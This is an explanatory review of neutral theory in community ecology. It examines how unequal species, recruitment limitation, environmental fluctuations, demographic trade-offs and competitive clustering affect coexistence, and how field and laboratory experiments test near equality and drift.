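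### Simulations with unequal species

Ecologists noticed this weakness before Hubbell's book came out. *Neutral theory in community ecology* (Zhou and Zhang, 2008) describes two studies, by Zhang and Lin in 1997 and by Yu, Terborgh and Potts in 1998, that let species in an early version of his model differ slightly in fecundity or mortality. In both studies, coexistence times fell dramatically, and the species with the higher fecundity or lower mortality soon dominated. Changing one rate at a time is a harsh test because a real species may make up for a high death rate by producing many seeds, as the next section discusses.

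In *A nearly neutral model of biodiversity* (2008), Zhou and Zhang found that slight differences in fecundity greatly shortened the time to extinction, even in large communities with short-range dispersal. The number of species fell sharply, and the distribution of abundances no longer looked neutral.

They still saw a use for the nearly neutral model. Under strict neutrality, chance determines which species are common, so it cannot explain why traits linked to competitive ability sometimes correlate with abundance. In the nearly neutral model, better competitors tend to be more common both locally and regionally. The differences between species work against coexistence, so they coexist for much less time than equal species would.

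### Winning by default

Hubbell's reply was that a better competitor often fails to turn up. The argument comes from Hurtt and Pacala (1995), in *The consequences of recruitment limitation*, who modelled plants competing for space as follows:

1. An adult dies at random and leaves a site open.
2. Seeds from some species reach the site. Others miss it, because plants cannot move and produce a limited number of seeds.
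3. The young plants that did arrive compete for the site.
4. If the strongest species is not among them, a weaker one wins by forfeit.

Suppose ten species have a strict ranking, so that the best one present always wins, and each has a 12 percent chance of reaching any given site. The top species wins 12 percent of sites. The bottom species wins only if it arrives and the other nine do not, which happens at 3.8 percent of sites, almost a third as often as the top species wins. If each species reached 90 percent of sites, the bottom one would win about one site in a billion.

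Hurtt and Pacala expected the effect to be strongest in diverse communities, where most species are rare and so fail to reach most sites. They argued that chance and history can largely shape a plant community even when its species differ strongly.

The figure of 12 percent comes from Barro Colorado, where Hubbell and his co-workers ran 200 seed traps for ten years and identified more than 1.3 million seeds for *Light-Gap Disturbances, Recruitment Limitation, and Tree Diversity in a Neotropical Forest* (1999). On average, 88 percent of species dropped no seeds into a given trap. Only seven species reached more than three quarters of the traps, and more than 50 species with adults in the plot reached none. Hubbell also calculated that a sapling competes with an average of just 6.3 neighbours on its way to the canopy, and concluded that many of the forest's canopy trees, perhaps most, had won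 their sites by default.

He claimed only that the loss of weaker competitors "can be nearly infinitely delayed," not that it can be prevented. Recruitment limitation is thus an equalizing mechanism, and a somewhat unreliable one. In the example above, the top species wins the most sites, so it has more adults in the next generation, and they scatter more seeds to more sites. As it spreads, its absence protects the weaker species at fewer sites.

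### How strong does the limitation have to be?

Peng, Zhou and Zhang (2012) point out in *Dispersal and recruitment limitation contribute differently to community assembly* that Hurtt and Pacala's model included varied sites and species with different niches, so it is hard to tell how much of the long coexistence came from recruitment limitation and how much from niche differences. When Tang and Zhou removed the niche differences in 2011, recruitment limitation had a much weaker effect and could not offset the fairly rapid exclusion of weaker species.

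That version had no geography, so Peng and colleagues built one on a grid of 128 by 128 identical cells, each with room for one adult. In every cycle, 5 percent of the adults died at random. Each plant produced F seeds, which scattered over a distance set by a parameter L, and the seeds that reached an empty cell competed for it. Species differed only in competitive ability, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.05. The team varied seed supply (F = 1, 10 or 100) and dispersal (L = 1, 8 or 64) separately. They ran each case 100 times and tracked diversity for 10,000 cycles without new species.

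Communities of equal species lost diversity very slowly, while communities of unequal species lost it quickly when seeds were plentiful and travelled far. Moderately limiting seed production (ten seeds per plant) or dispersal (a dispersal parameter of 8) made almost no difference. With one seed per plant, diversity held up well only at the smallest inequality, 0.005. The shortest dispersal alone did not have this effect.

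A rough calculation shows why ten seeds per cell are nearly as bad for the weaker species as a hundred. It assumes that each seed's chance of winning a cell is its weight divided by the total weight of all the seeds that arrive there, and that better seeds have slightly more weight. A seed that arrives alone wins whatever its ability, so an advantage has no effect. If k seeds arrive, a small advantage has on average (k − 1)/k of its full effect, because the seed's own weight is part of the total. That fraction is half with two seeds and nine tenths with ten. The next table averages it over cells that receive different numbers of seeds by chance, then applies the average to two species that start with equal numbers and differ in ability by a typical amount, over 10,000 cycles (500 complete turnovers).

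| Seeds per plant | Part of the advantage that counts | Ratio of stronger to weaker, inequality 0.005 | Inequality 0.01 | Inequality 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 16 to 1 | 270 to 1 | weaker species lost |
| 10 | 89% | 12 to 1 | 150 to 1 | weaker species lost |
| 1 | 23% | 1.9 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 | 700 to 1 |

One seed per plant per cycle is a severe restriction. The average plant lives for 20 cycles, so it produces about 20 seeds in its life, and more than a third of empty cells receive no seeds in a given cycle. Even then, the weaker species declines at about a quarter of its previous rate, so exclusion takes roughly four times as long but still happens.

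This makes the Barro Colorado evidence look weaker. The traps caught about 6,500 seeds each, so seed was not scarce, but the seeds at any one spot came from few species. That resembles the model's short dispersal more than its shortage of seeds, and short dispersal was the less effective of the two. The comparison is loose, since most seeds die long before they compete for a place in the canopy. But a sapling with 6.3 neighbours competes in a group of about seven, and in a lottery of that size a small advantage keeps about 86 percent of its value. Hubbell's case is stronger if the best competitor present always wins, as in the ranking of ten species, because a weaker species can then win by forfeit where it would otherwise be certain to lose. Forfeits do little for nearly neutral species, which differ by a percent or two and win roughly in proportion to their numbers.

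Peng and colleagues also let new species form and ran the model for 30,000 cycles. When inequality was smallest and each plant produced one seed, the distribution of species abundances matched the neutral one. But among the common species, better competitors were still more abundant.

### Species that are equal only on average

Another way to relax the assumption is to let species differ in fitness at any given moment but not in the long run. Part of the motivation was that forest populations change faster than drift allows, which a later section covers. Kalyuzhny, Kadmon and Shnerb (2014), in *A generalized neutral theory explains static and dynamic properties of biotic communities*, changed one step of Hubbell's model. When a tree dies and a local offspring replaces it, each species' chance of supplying that offspring is proportional to its number of trees multiplied by its current fitness.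 Each species occasionally gets a new fitness, drawn independently from the same distribution. A species may therefore have a good decade and then a bad one, but no species is fitter on average.

They estimated how often fitness changes from the five-yearly Barro Colorado censuses. A population that had grown or shrunk between two censuses had a 75 percent chance of continuing in the same direction until the next. If a new draw of fitness is equally likely to favour or harm a species, that figure implies an even chance of a new draw every five years, or one every ten years on average. They estimated the size of the fluctuations by fitting the population changes, and found a large standard deviation, about 90 percent of mean fitness.

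With these values, the model reproduced the spread of population changes over 20 years, which the purely neutral version could not do. It fitted the abundance distribution about as well (R² of 0.927, against 0.930 for the neutral version), although the fluctuations had not been tuned to that distribution. Matching several patterns with one set of parameters is better evidence than fitting abundances alone.

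Fluctuations also changed extinction times. In simulated regions of 100,000 individuals, a neutral species' expected lifetime rose roughly in proportion to its starting numbers, which gives common species unrealistically long lives. With fluctuations, the expected lifetime levelled off, because every population varied widely around the same average size and its starting size soon stopped mattering. Rare species could last longer than under drift. That benefit disappeared when Kalyuzhny and colleagues made new species form ten times as often, probably because having more species weakens the protection.

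### When fluctuations protect a species and when they harm it

The protection is the storage effect, which the section on stabilization illustrated with eight red trees and two green ones. This effect depends on what the weather acts on.

In that example the weather determined which species filled a gap, and this favoured the rare green trees. Suppose it instead determines which species loses a tree, while seedlings fill the gap in proportion to each species' original numbers. The odds are then exactly reversed. Green has a 10 percent chance of gaining a tree (0.5 × 0.2) and a 40 percent chance of losing one (0.5 × 0.8), so the same fluctuations now push the rare species towards extinction.

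Danino, Shnerb and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of environmental stochasticity on species richness in neutral communities*, describe two more cases in which rare species have no protection. In one, two trees meet at random and the fitter one's offspring replaces the other. A rare species gains only as much in good years as it loses in bad ones, because each contest involves only those two trees. In the other, conditions last a whole generation, so every adult dies and is replaced under the same conditions, and no survivors from better years remain to sustain the species.

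For weak fluctuations that act on seedlings, their equations imply that a rare species' growth rate is about

σ²(1 − δ)/K − s

per generation. Here σ is the standard deviation of each species' log fitness, δ is how long conditions last, in generations, K is the number of resident species, and s is any fixed disadvantage of the rare species.

Suppose fitness varies by 30 percent and conditions last a fifth of a generation, roughly as estimated for Barro Colorado. A species can then recover from rarity with a fixed disadvantage of up to about 7 percent against one resident species, but only about 0.04 percent against 200. The limit falls because the good and bad years of many species largely cancel out, so a rare species seldom finds all its competitors doing badly at once. The buffering is therefore much better at stopping one species from taking over than at protecting each of several hundred.

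A positive growth rate does not guarantee that a species will persist longer either, because the fluctuations also make populations more variable. Danino and colleagues simulated a community of 10,000 individuals in which one birth in a thousand founded a new species. Without fluctuations, it held about 70 species. Stronger fluctuations raised that number when conditions changed quickly and lowered it when conditions lasted a long time.

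In one model, species had permanent differences in fitness with a standard deviation of 8 percent. In a constant environment, one species took over and the rest became rare. Adding environmental fluctuations restored diversity, and very strong fluctuations made the permanent differences irrelevant. When conditions lasted 0.6 of a generation, the number of species peaked at an intermediate strength of fluctuation. Beyond that, the extra variability reduced the number of species more than buffering increased it.

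Kalyuzhny and colleagues ran a similar test in a nearly isolated community of 20,000 individuals, where one species had a lasting advantage over 2,000 species in the surrounding pool that were equal to one another. Without fluctuations, the favored species ended up with more than 16,000 of the individuals at each advantage they tried. With fluctuations, many species coexisted with it. When its advantage was larger, it dominated again, but stronger fluctuations let many species coexist even then.

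### Is this still neutral theory?

Kalyuzhny and colleagues call their model neutral because all species have the same average fitness, and also a niche theory because species respond differently to the environment. The second description seems better. At any moment, trees of different species have different chances of leaving offspring, so the model does not meet the definition of neutral used here. More importantly, a species that becomes rare tends to recover, which makes the storage effect a stabilizing mechanism. Species in the model can coexist despite a fixed fitness advantage, as they ordinarily can in a stabilized community, so the model cannot show that near equality is enough to prevent exclusion.

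The storage effect may also stabilize groups of species without stabilizing the species within them. Danino and colleagues note that two species that respond identically to temperature and rainfall count as one in their model, however different they look. If the 200 species of a forest fell into ten such groups, fluctuations would help a rare group recover, but the species within each group would have their good and bad years together. The rarer species in a group would therefore have no advantage over the others, and drift would keep removing them one by one.

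## Trade-offs as a source of near equality, and how long it lasts

Purves and Turnbull (2010) point out in *Different but equal* that plant species growing side by side often differ at least tenfold in death rate, growth rate or seed size. If such species have nearly equal fitness, these differences must cancel out. Hubbell thought they do, because a species whose members die young can compensate by reproducing faster. Ecologists call this an equalizing trade-off, and call species with the same resulting fitness functionally equivalent.

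### Two different species with equal fitness

Suppose a forest has 500 sites, half of them held by a slow species and half by a fast one. Each year 2 percent of the slow trees die, and each slow tree sheds 2 seeds. For the fast species the figures are 10 percent and 10 seeds. An average tree of either species therefore sheds 100 seeds in its lifetime. One year goes as follows:

1. Five slow trees and 25 fast ones die, which opens 30 sites.
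2. The slow trees shed 500 seeds and the fast trees 2,500.
3. Seeds win sites in proportion to their numbers, so the slow species fills 5 sites and the fast one 25.

Each species replaces exactly the trees it lost. With 400 slow trees and 100 fast ones, 8 slow and 10 fast trees die, and the same number of each replace them. The species differ fivefold in their rates of both death and replacement, yet no mixture of the two tends to shift toward either species.

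Lin, Zhang and He (2009), in *Demographic trade-offs in a neutral model explain death-rate–abundance-rank relationship*, simulated pairs like this in a community of 500. Each species' chance of taking over equalled its starting share, as it does for identical species, but coexistence times varied more than tenfold with the death rates. If death rates are low, the reasoning used for the Moran model gives

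exclusion time = −K[L₁x ln x + L₂(1 − x) ln(1 − x)] years

where K is the number of sites, x is the share of species 1, and L₁ and L₂ are the two average lifespans in years. From equal shares, the slow and fast trees coexist for about 10,400 years. When one species is rare, its own lifespan matters most. The pair lasts about 1,200 years if the slow species starts with 1 percent of the sites, but only 480 if the fast one does.

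Lin and colleagues also let new species with random death rates enter a region of 200,000 individuals. Long-lived species accumulated because they were more likely to persist while rare, but the most common species tended to have higher death rates. Lin and colleagues suggest that this accumulation explains why most tree species on Barro Colorado are shade-tolerant and have low mortality.

The equality holds only while the forest stays full. Martin and Steinsaltz (2026), in *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories in Resource-Constrained Populations*, studied types with the same lifetime reproduction but different speeds of life. After a catastrophe, the faster type fills more of the empty space. If it lives 10 percent faster and starts with half the population, a storm that kills half of each type raises its share by a little under 2 percentage points. Between catastrophes, chance favours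 the slower type, because a faster species' numbers usually fluctuate more at random, which puts it at greater risk of extinction (*The advantage of being slow*, 2017). This effect vanishes in large populations. The speed that evolution favours in Martin and Steinsaltz's model therefore depends on how often and how severely catastrophes strike.

### How exact does the trade-off have to be?

Purves and Turnbull accept that trade-offs are common. A plant that puts more carbon into roots has less for flowers, so species that live long tend to produce fewer seeds. But the biology of roots and flowers determines the shape of this trade-off, and nothing makes that shape give every species equal fitness. Equal fitness requires the product of lifespan and fecundity to be the same for every species, and only one of the possible trade-off curves meets this condition. Purves and Turnbull liken the prior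 probability of neutrality (its probability before seeing any data) to the chance of drawing that curve at random.

The same problem arises for animals that trade the number of litters against litter size. According to *The biased evolution of generation time* (2015), lifetime reproduction stays constant only if litter size falls in a straight line as adult survival rises. To match the lifetime reproduction of a species that breeds once, a species whose adults average two litters must have litters exactly half as large.

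A small change in conditions can upset even an exact trade-off. If a drought adds one percentage point to both death rates in the forest above, the slow trees' lifetime output falls from 100 seeds to 67 and the fast trees' to 91. The fast species is now 36 percent fitter, even though the drought killed the same fraction of each. A drought that doubled both death rates would preserve the equality. Purves and Turnbull acknowledge such exceptions but think it very unlikely that every influence on a real community would preserve equality.

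They also changed the trade-off itself, making the death rate proportional to fecundity raised to a power φ. Species have equal fitness only when φ is 1. The most fecund species win if φ is lower, and the longest-lived win if it is higher. In their simulations, a few species with similar traits soon dominated. Species disappeared even faster when each received its own small random difference in death rate, because species with similar traits then had unequal fitness too.

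The probability argument is weaker than these simulations. Any exact curve has almost no chance of being drawn from an infinite set, and Purves and Turnbull don't say how likely the various curves are. Hubbell's defenders can also reply that near equality is enough. What matters then is how close the trade-off must come, which the power φ makes it possible to calculate. The fitness ratio of two species is their fecundity ratio raised to the power 1 − φ. Drift outweighs a fitness gap when the gap multiplied by the number of individuals is below about 2.5, which gives these limits:

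| Fecundity ratio of the two species | Largest departure of φ from 1, with 1,000 individuals | With 100,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.026 | 0.00026 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | 0.000036 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.000011 |

Even in a small community, species that differ tenfold therefore behave as equals only if the trade-off is almost perfect. The trade-off can be less exact for species that are already similar.

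The reply is more plausible if "enough" means slow exclusion rather than effective equality. With φ at 0.99, a tenfold difference in fecundity leaves a fitness gap of 2.3 percent. If the weaker species lives for 50 years on average, it takes about 15,000 years to decline a thousandfold once it is rare, longer than the time since the last ice age. With φ at 0.9, the same decline takes about 1,700 years. For a plant that lives only two years, it takes about 600 years even with φ at 0.99. An imperfect trade-off can therefore keep very different trees together for a long time, but only if it is accurate to within a few percent.

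Hubbell inferred this accuracy from the trees' persistence, since a much fitter species would already have displaced the rest. But stabilizing mechanisms can also make species persist. Doncaster (2009), in *Ecological Equivalence*, notes that at a stable equilibrium every species has zero net growth, even if their fitness would differ greatly in an empty habitat. A strong competitor and a weaker species that spreads quickly into gaps can therefore look equivalent in a steady forest, and only a disturbance to their numbers reveals the difference. Purves and Turnbull similarly point out that the trade-offs ecologists observe may themselves be stabilizing.

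Trade-offs still leave room for drift. A forest may keep a steady mix of fast-growing pioneers and slow-growing, shade-tolerant trees while the abundances of species within each type drift. Near equality would then have to hold only among similar species, a much easier condition to meet.

### How competition forms clusters

Competition can produce such groups by itself, as Marten Scheffer and Egbert van Nes found in 2006. The simulation by Fort and colleagues, described earlier, shows why. Its 200 species sit at equal distances along a niche axis of length 1 whose ends join, and competition between two species at distance d has strength e^(−(d/0.3)²). Suppose four species sit a quarter of the axis apart. A species midway between two of them is far from both but competes strongly with two neighbours instead of one, so in total it faces about 1.9 percent more competition than the four do. That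 is enough for a thousandfold decline in about 360 generations. A species right next to one of the four faces only 0.16 percent more, so the same decline takes about 4,200 generations. This fits the simulation, in which the gaps between clusters emptied long before the clusters shrank to single species.

Species within a cluster therefore overlap almost completely and differ very little in fitness. But sorting along the axis does not remove other differences. Fort and colleagues found that clusters survived when species' carrying capacities varied by up to about 10 percent, but that large random variation generally destroyed the clusters.

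Clusters can last if something keeps resupplying or protecting their members. D'Andrea, Riolo and Ostling (2019), in *Generalizing clusters of similar species as a signature of coexistence under competition*, added chance and immigration to several niche models. In the Lotka–Volterra version, with 21,000 individuals and a regional pool of about 400 species, more than 80 of 100 simulated communities had significant clusters. Only 7 or 8 percent of neutral communities did, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. The clusters lost species without immigration, but too much immigration blurred them. Specialized enemies or a regularly changing environment can also maintain clusters.

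Some real species show this pattern. In *The Evolution of Functionally Redundant Species; Evidence from Beetles*, Scheffer and colleagues (2015) found that diving beetles living in the same place are either very similar in size or differ by at least 35 percent, while differences of 10 to 20 percent are rare. This supports the sorting, but body size alone cannot show whether the similar beetles have equal fitness or are slowly excluding one another. Caution is also needed because, in the model in *Departures from neutrality induced by niche and relative fitness differences* (2015), communities with niches could resemble neutral ones because fitness differences masked the effect of niches on abundance, not because the species had become equal.

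### Evolution towards equality and away from it

Species can also become more alike by evolving. In a 2019 model by Mark McPeek, two consumers competing for the same resources evolved until they were ecologically identical, and then coexisted. Pásztor, Barabás and Meszéna, in *Competitive exclusion and evolution*, repeated the simulation with small changes. When they raised a parameter controlling one consumer's trait variation from 30 to 31, the two still converged, but that consumer died out. Giving one consumer a head start towards the best trait value also drove the other extinct. Convergence was common in the model, but coexistence afterwards required very closely matched species.

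Pásztor and colleagues add that identical species do not stay identical. Eventually a mutation gives one of them a slight advantage, and if the species overlap completely, the mutant's descendants displace all the others. They concede that drift is very slow in large populations, but useful mutations also appear most often in those populations.

For example, suppose one birth in a million brings a mutation with a 1 percent advantage, and one such mutant in a hundred escapes early loss. In a community of 100,000, a successful mutant appears after about 1,000 generations on average, whereas drift alone would take about 69,000 generations to remove one of two equal species. In a community of 1,000, a successful mutant would take about 100,000 generations to appear, but drift removes a species in about 700. Mutation therefore ends neutral coexistence in large communities, where drift alone would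 have let it last much longer.

The other species may acquire useful mutations too. Rosindell, Harmon and Etienne (2015), in *Unifying ecology and macroevolution with individual-based theory*, added heritable fitness to Hubbell's model. In one simulation of 100,000 individuals, a mutation raised or lowered the offspring's fitness by 1 percent in one of every 10,000 births. Individuals alive at the same time stayed nearly equal, and the standard deviation of their fitness rarely exceeded the size of one such change. But average fitness kept rising, so species that did not improve fell behind and disappeared.

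This supports the view that species in a community are nearly equal at any one moment. Abundances still roughly followed the log-series, with some additional very common species. But near equality does little to protect any particular species, because the newcomers that maintain it also replace older species. Fitness rose faster in larger communities, so a species there had to improve faster to keep up.

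### When an equalizing change also alters overlap

So far, the fitness gap has changed while niche overlap stayed the same, but in practice one trait often affects both. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, examined this in MacArthur's consumer-resource model.

Imagine two finches that eat seeds of different sizes. Let z₁ and z₂ be their preferred sizes, measured from the most plentiful size, w the range of sizes each finch eats, and W the spread of sizes in the seed supply. In the simple case where finches die only through competition, Song and colleagues' formulas become

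ρ = e^(−(z₁ − z₂)²/4w²)

κ₁/κ₂ = e^((z₂² − z₁²)/2(w² + W²))

Both depend on the finches' preferred seed sizes. A finch gains fitness as its preferred size approaches the most plentiful size, but this may also bring it closer to its competitor's preferred size. The table starts with a stronger finch at z₁ = 0.2 and a weaker one at z₂ = 1, with w² = 1 and W² = 3, and then narrows the gap in three ways. The last column gives the weaker finch's growth rate when rare as a percentage of its growth rate in an empty habitat.

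| Change | Overlap ρ | Fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ | Coexistence requires a ratio below | Weaker finch's growth when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.17 | +3.9% |
| Weaker finch's preference moves to 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.027 | 1.023 | −0.4% |
| Weaker finch's preference moves to −0.5 | 0.88 | 1.027 | 1.13 | +9.2% |
| Seed sizes become more varied (W² = 8) | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.17 | +10.1% |

The first two changes both reduce the fitness gap from 13 to 2.7 percent. One turns coexistence into exclusion, because the finches now prefer nearly the same seeds. The other more than doubles the weaker finch's growth when rare, because its preferred seed size is now on the other side of the most plentiful size. Only the change in the seed supply leaves overlap unchanged. Death rates also affect only the fitness ratio in this model, so a disease that kills more of the stronger finch can be purely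 equalizing. Song and colleagues found that changing the fitness ratio without changing overlap requires special conditions, and that the direction of the side effect depends on the details of the model.

Making the finches more similar does not prevent exclusion either. One finch is excluded if the weaker finch's preference lies between about 0.07 and 0.6, except at exactly 0.2, where the finches are identical. This happens because a small difference d in preference changes the fitness ratio roughly in proportion to d but reduces overlap only in proportion to d², so a difference of 0.01 creates a small fitness gap and almost no stabilization to offset it. This undermines the idea that communities can pass smoothly from neutrality to stable coexistence as their species diverge. Song and colleagues make an exception for small communities, where drift overwhelms very small fitness gaps.

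Whether a change counts as purely equalizing can depend on how stabilization is defined. Chesson's theory has one version for two species and another for whole communities, and Song and colleagues show that the two versions' definitions of stabilization never match. In the first section, a disease reduced the stronger species' fitness from 1.8 to 1.3 times that of the weaker, with an overlap ρ of 2/3. By the two-species definition, stabilization is 1 − ρ, which stayed at 1/3. By the community definition, it is (1 − ρ)(κ₁ + κ₂)/2, which fell from 0.47 to 0.38 if the weaker species' fitness is 1. Under both versions, the disease still lets the weaker species recover from rarity.

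Song and colleagues conclude that equalizing and stabilizing are best seen as combined effects of an underlying change, not as causes of coexistence. Showing that a measure narrows the gap between competitors is therefore not enough to call it "only" equalizing, because it may have other effects. If overlap was complete and stays complete, the measure can only delay exclusion, but if it changes what the competitors depend on, the result may be better or worse than a delay.

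A trade-off can also make the outcome of competition depend on the species' initial abundances. DeMalach, Shnerb and Fukami (2018), in *Alternative states in plant communities driven by a life-history tradeoff*, modelled two plant species, one better at establishing itself and the other longer-lived. When both produced few seeds, whichever species started out more common could exclude the other. Their advantages offset each other, but the species that became rare declined further.

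## Field and laboratory tests of near equality and drift

A single trait can change both the fitness gap and the niche overlap between two species, so ecologists cannot use how similar species look to determine how they compete. Abundance patterns are also weak evidence, because models with and without stabilization fit them about equally well. Ecologists get better evidence by measuring how fast populations grow, or by altering a community and tracking what happens.

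### Measuring stabilization and the fitness gap

Adler and colleagues proposed three such tests, each more demanding than the last:

1. Measure stabilization by finding how a species' per-head growth changes as its share of the community rises. Growth falls if the species limits itself more than it limits others, and stays level if it harms all species equally.
2. Compare stabilization with the fitness gap. Fit a competition model to the growth data, then set competition between species equal to competition within them. Any differences in growth that remain are fitness differences.
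3. Remove stabilization, in a simulation or in real plots, and see how much faster species disappear.

Many tropical and temperate trees pass a partial version of the first test, because members of their own species hinder their establishment and survival more than other species do. Adler and colleagues warn that this evidence is not enough, since an advantage that rare species have as seedlings may disappear later in life. The same species also rarely occurs at both low and high abundance in natural communities, so experimenters may have to create that range.

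For *Niche and neutral controls over the coexistence of serpentine annual plants*, Levine and Hille Ris Lambers (2007) sowed plots with ten Californian species that grow on serpentine, a poor soil rich in magnesium, and varied each species' share of the community from 1 to 100 percent. Stabilization varied a good deal, even among these similar plants in one meadow. Some species' per capita growth slowed as they became common, as stabilization predicts, while others hardly responded. For example, only a small fraction of *Micropus californicus* seeds germinated each year, so most of the population lay dormant in the soil, where competition could not affect it.

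### Taking stabilization away

In the third test on these plants, the same two ecologists compared plots with normal competition to plots in which they replaced each species' real seed output with the output it would have had without stabilization (Levine and HilleRisLambers 2009, *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*).

Both treatments began with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided evenly by weight among the ten species. In the normal plots, the team harvested all the new seed, added an estimate of the old seed still alive in the soil, scaled the total back to 15 grams per square metre and sowed it in a new plot beside the old one. In the removal plots, they measured how well each species germinated, survived and reproduced. They calculated how fast its population would have grown if every plant had harmed all species equally, and sowed the next plot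 in the resulting proportions.

For two species, the growth factor they used works out as

yearly growth of species 1 = (1 − g₁)d₁ + g₁λ₁ × [1 − (1 − g₂)d₂] / (g₂λ₂)

Here g is the fraction of seeds that germinate, d is the fraction of ungerminated seeds that survive the year in the soil, and λ is the number of seeds a germinated plant produces without competition. The first term counts old seeds and the second counts new ones. Neither term depends on how common species 1 is, so a species gains no growth advantage when it becomes rare.

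Suppose that each year half of each species' seeds germinate, half of the rest survive, and plants of species 1 make half as many seeds as plants of species 2. Species 1 then shrinks to 62.5 percent of its numbers each year. Without dormant seeds it would shrink to 50 percent, so a seed bank slows exclusion but does not prevent it.

The calculated growth rates differed between species by several orders of magnitude, so these species are far from equal. Projecting the rates forward gave a community that was 99.9 percent *Salvia columbariae*, a small sage, after 15 years. In a second method, which simulated all ten species together using average rates from two years, the community took 29 years to reach the same point.

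At the end of the two-generation field experiment, Shannon diversity was a third lower in the removal plots than in the normal ones. This index rises with the number of species and the evenness of their abundances. The difference was 0.67, which implies values of about 1.3 in the removal plots and 2.0 in the normal plots. These values are equivalent to about four and seven equally common species, respectively.

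Drift alone is very unlikely to have produced the difference of 0.67. Levine and HilleRisLambers simulated ten equal species 100,000 times, with the same numbers of seeds and realistic variation between individual plants, and found that the chance of a difference that large was below one in 10,000. Diversity in the normal plots also fell further than drift alone could explain, so fitness differences were changing those communities too, though stabilization limited the change.

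According to Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity*, Levine guessed that about 90 percent of his colleagues thought the experiment elegant and about 10 percent did not believe it, because using a mathematical model to eliminate all niche differences seemed too good to be true. The doubt is reasonable because the plants in the removal plots still differed in root depth, from 50 to 169 centimetres, and in when they shed their seeds, from April to August. Only the sowing followed the model, so the result depends on the accuracy of the model's growth rates. The team had compared eight models of how crowding reduces seed production and used the one that fitted best. They also confirmed in separate plots that species grew faster when rare, a finding that does not depend on the removal method.

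Two generations are too few to show species disappearing. But near equality could explain why these plants live together only if the fitness gaps were wrong by a very large factor.

### Matched competitors and slow exclusion

Other experiments support the more modest claim that closely matched competitors take longer to exclude each other. In a study published in 2007, Ray Dybzinski and David Tilman measured how far each of several prairie perennials reduced soil nitrate and light when grown alone, then grew pairs of them together for 11 years. In six of eight pairs, the species that needed less of both resources excluded the other. In the remaining two, one species needed less nitrogen and the other less light, and both persisted. Exclusion was slower when the species' requirements were more similar. Marc Cadotte's work with aquatic microcosms, also published in 2007, supports the same claim.

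These experiments compared different pairs of species instead of reducing the fitness difference within one pair. The closely matched pairs may also have differed from the others in niche overlap, so the results do not isolate the effect of equalizing. They do show slow exclusion continuing until one species was lost, which a forest census cannot show.

*Regional Processes Mediate Ecological Selection and the Distribution of Plant Diversity* (2025) reports a field experiment that varied how much seed reached plant communities and how many species the seed came from. When less seed arrived and it came from more species, the dominant grass, big bluestem, established less often and spread less. Weaker competitors then established and increased, and communities differed more from one another.

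This is probably the best field evidence so far for Hurtt and Pacala's idea that weaker species can win sites by default. The differences persisted for five years, but big bluestem is a long-lived perennial, so five years is too short to tell whether it had lost its advantage or only been delayed. The result supports the view that recruitment limitation delays exclusion, but it does not show for how long.

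### Damselflies that behave as equals

The best-known field example of apparent equality is *Enallagma* damselflies, whose larvae live together in lakes. In 2010 Adam Siepielski and colleagues reported experiments in which they changed the relative abundance of two species while holding the total number of larvae constant. Neither species grew faster or survived better when it was rare, but raising the total number slowed growth and increased mortality. The larvae evidently competed, but the species of their competitors made no detectable difference.

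This is what neutral theory predicts, and it is much stronger evidence than a fitted abundance curve. Still, an experiment can only rule out effects large enough to detect. In the Lotka–Volterra model used earlier, with a growth rate of 1 per generation, each of two equal species with an overlap of 0.99 grows by only about 1 percent per generation when rare. Few field experiments could measure an advantage this small. Yet with 100,000 individuals, it creates a barrier to extinction of about 250 on the scale used earlier, where a barrier of 26 meant hundreds of billions of generations before extinction. Two species can therefore look neutral in an experiment and still coexist stably in a large lake.

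The experiments also covered only the larval stage, so they could have missed differences between adults. They support near equality among these damselflies, but not the claim that drift determines how common each species is.

### Rocky shores and coral reefs

If species are equal, removing one should let the others expand in proportion to their existing shares. Suppose mussels hold 60 percent of the space on a rock and three other species hold 20, 10 and 10 percent. After the mussels are removed, the others should on average take up about 50, 25 and 25 percent, apart from the effects of new arrivals.

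Timothy Wootton tested a neutral model on the rocky shore of Tatoosh Island, off Washington State. He estimated the model's rates from field observations, then compared its predictions with the results of an experiment that removed the dominant competitor, the California mussel. The model matched the overall distribution of species abundances on the shore but predicted the response to the removal poorly. Wootton concluded in 2005 that differences in how species interact were essential to the outcome.

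A defender could call the test unfair because Hubbell meant his theory for species with a similar way of life, while seaweeds and mussels share little beyond a need for space on the rock. That difference limits what the result implies for, say, shade-tolerant trees. Even so, a good abundance fit does not show that species are equal, because the fit looked good for a community in which equality clearly failed.

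Maria Dornelas, Sean Connolly and Terence Hughes tested neutral theory on Indo-Pacific corals in 2006. On single reefs, a lognormal curve fitted species abundances better than neutral models did. The mismatch was more serious between reefs, where communities were less similar on average than neutral theory predicts and their similarity varied far more. Many critics of neutral theory expected the opposite, because if species had consistent competitive advantages, the same corals should dominate everywhere and reefs should be more similar than the theory predicts. Dornelas and her colleagues attributed the mismatch to environmental conditions that varied between places and over time.

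Volkov, Hubbell and two co-authors replied in 2007 with a model that treats species as alike and non-interacting, and it fitted abundances both on reefs and in tropical forests. The model answered the objection about abundance curves more than the one about differences between reefs. Azaele and colleagues note that the skew of abundances in tropical forests and coral reefs usually indicates an advantage for rare species, but their forest fits showed that limited immigration can produce a similar skew.

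### Forests that change too fast

Neutral theory's predictions about time have matched data less well than its predictions about abundance. Under drift alone, a common species' age in generations is roughly proportional to its number of individuals. A tree species with ten million members and a generation time of 50 years would be about 500 million years old, several times as old as flowering plants. A songbird species with 100 million members and a generation time of about three years would be about 300 million years old, which is older than birds. *Neutral dynamics with environmental noise* (2015) contrasts such figures with fossil evidence that a typical species lasts a few million years.

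In *A niche remedy for the dynamical problems of neutral theory*, Noble and Fagan (2011) distinguish this "species age problem" from a "species lifetime problem", in which the average species in Hubbell's model dies out too soon. Both problems arise because each species in the model starts as one individual. Counting a lineage as a species only after it has lasted a while raises the average lifetime but does not make species become common any faster.

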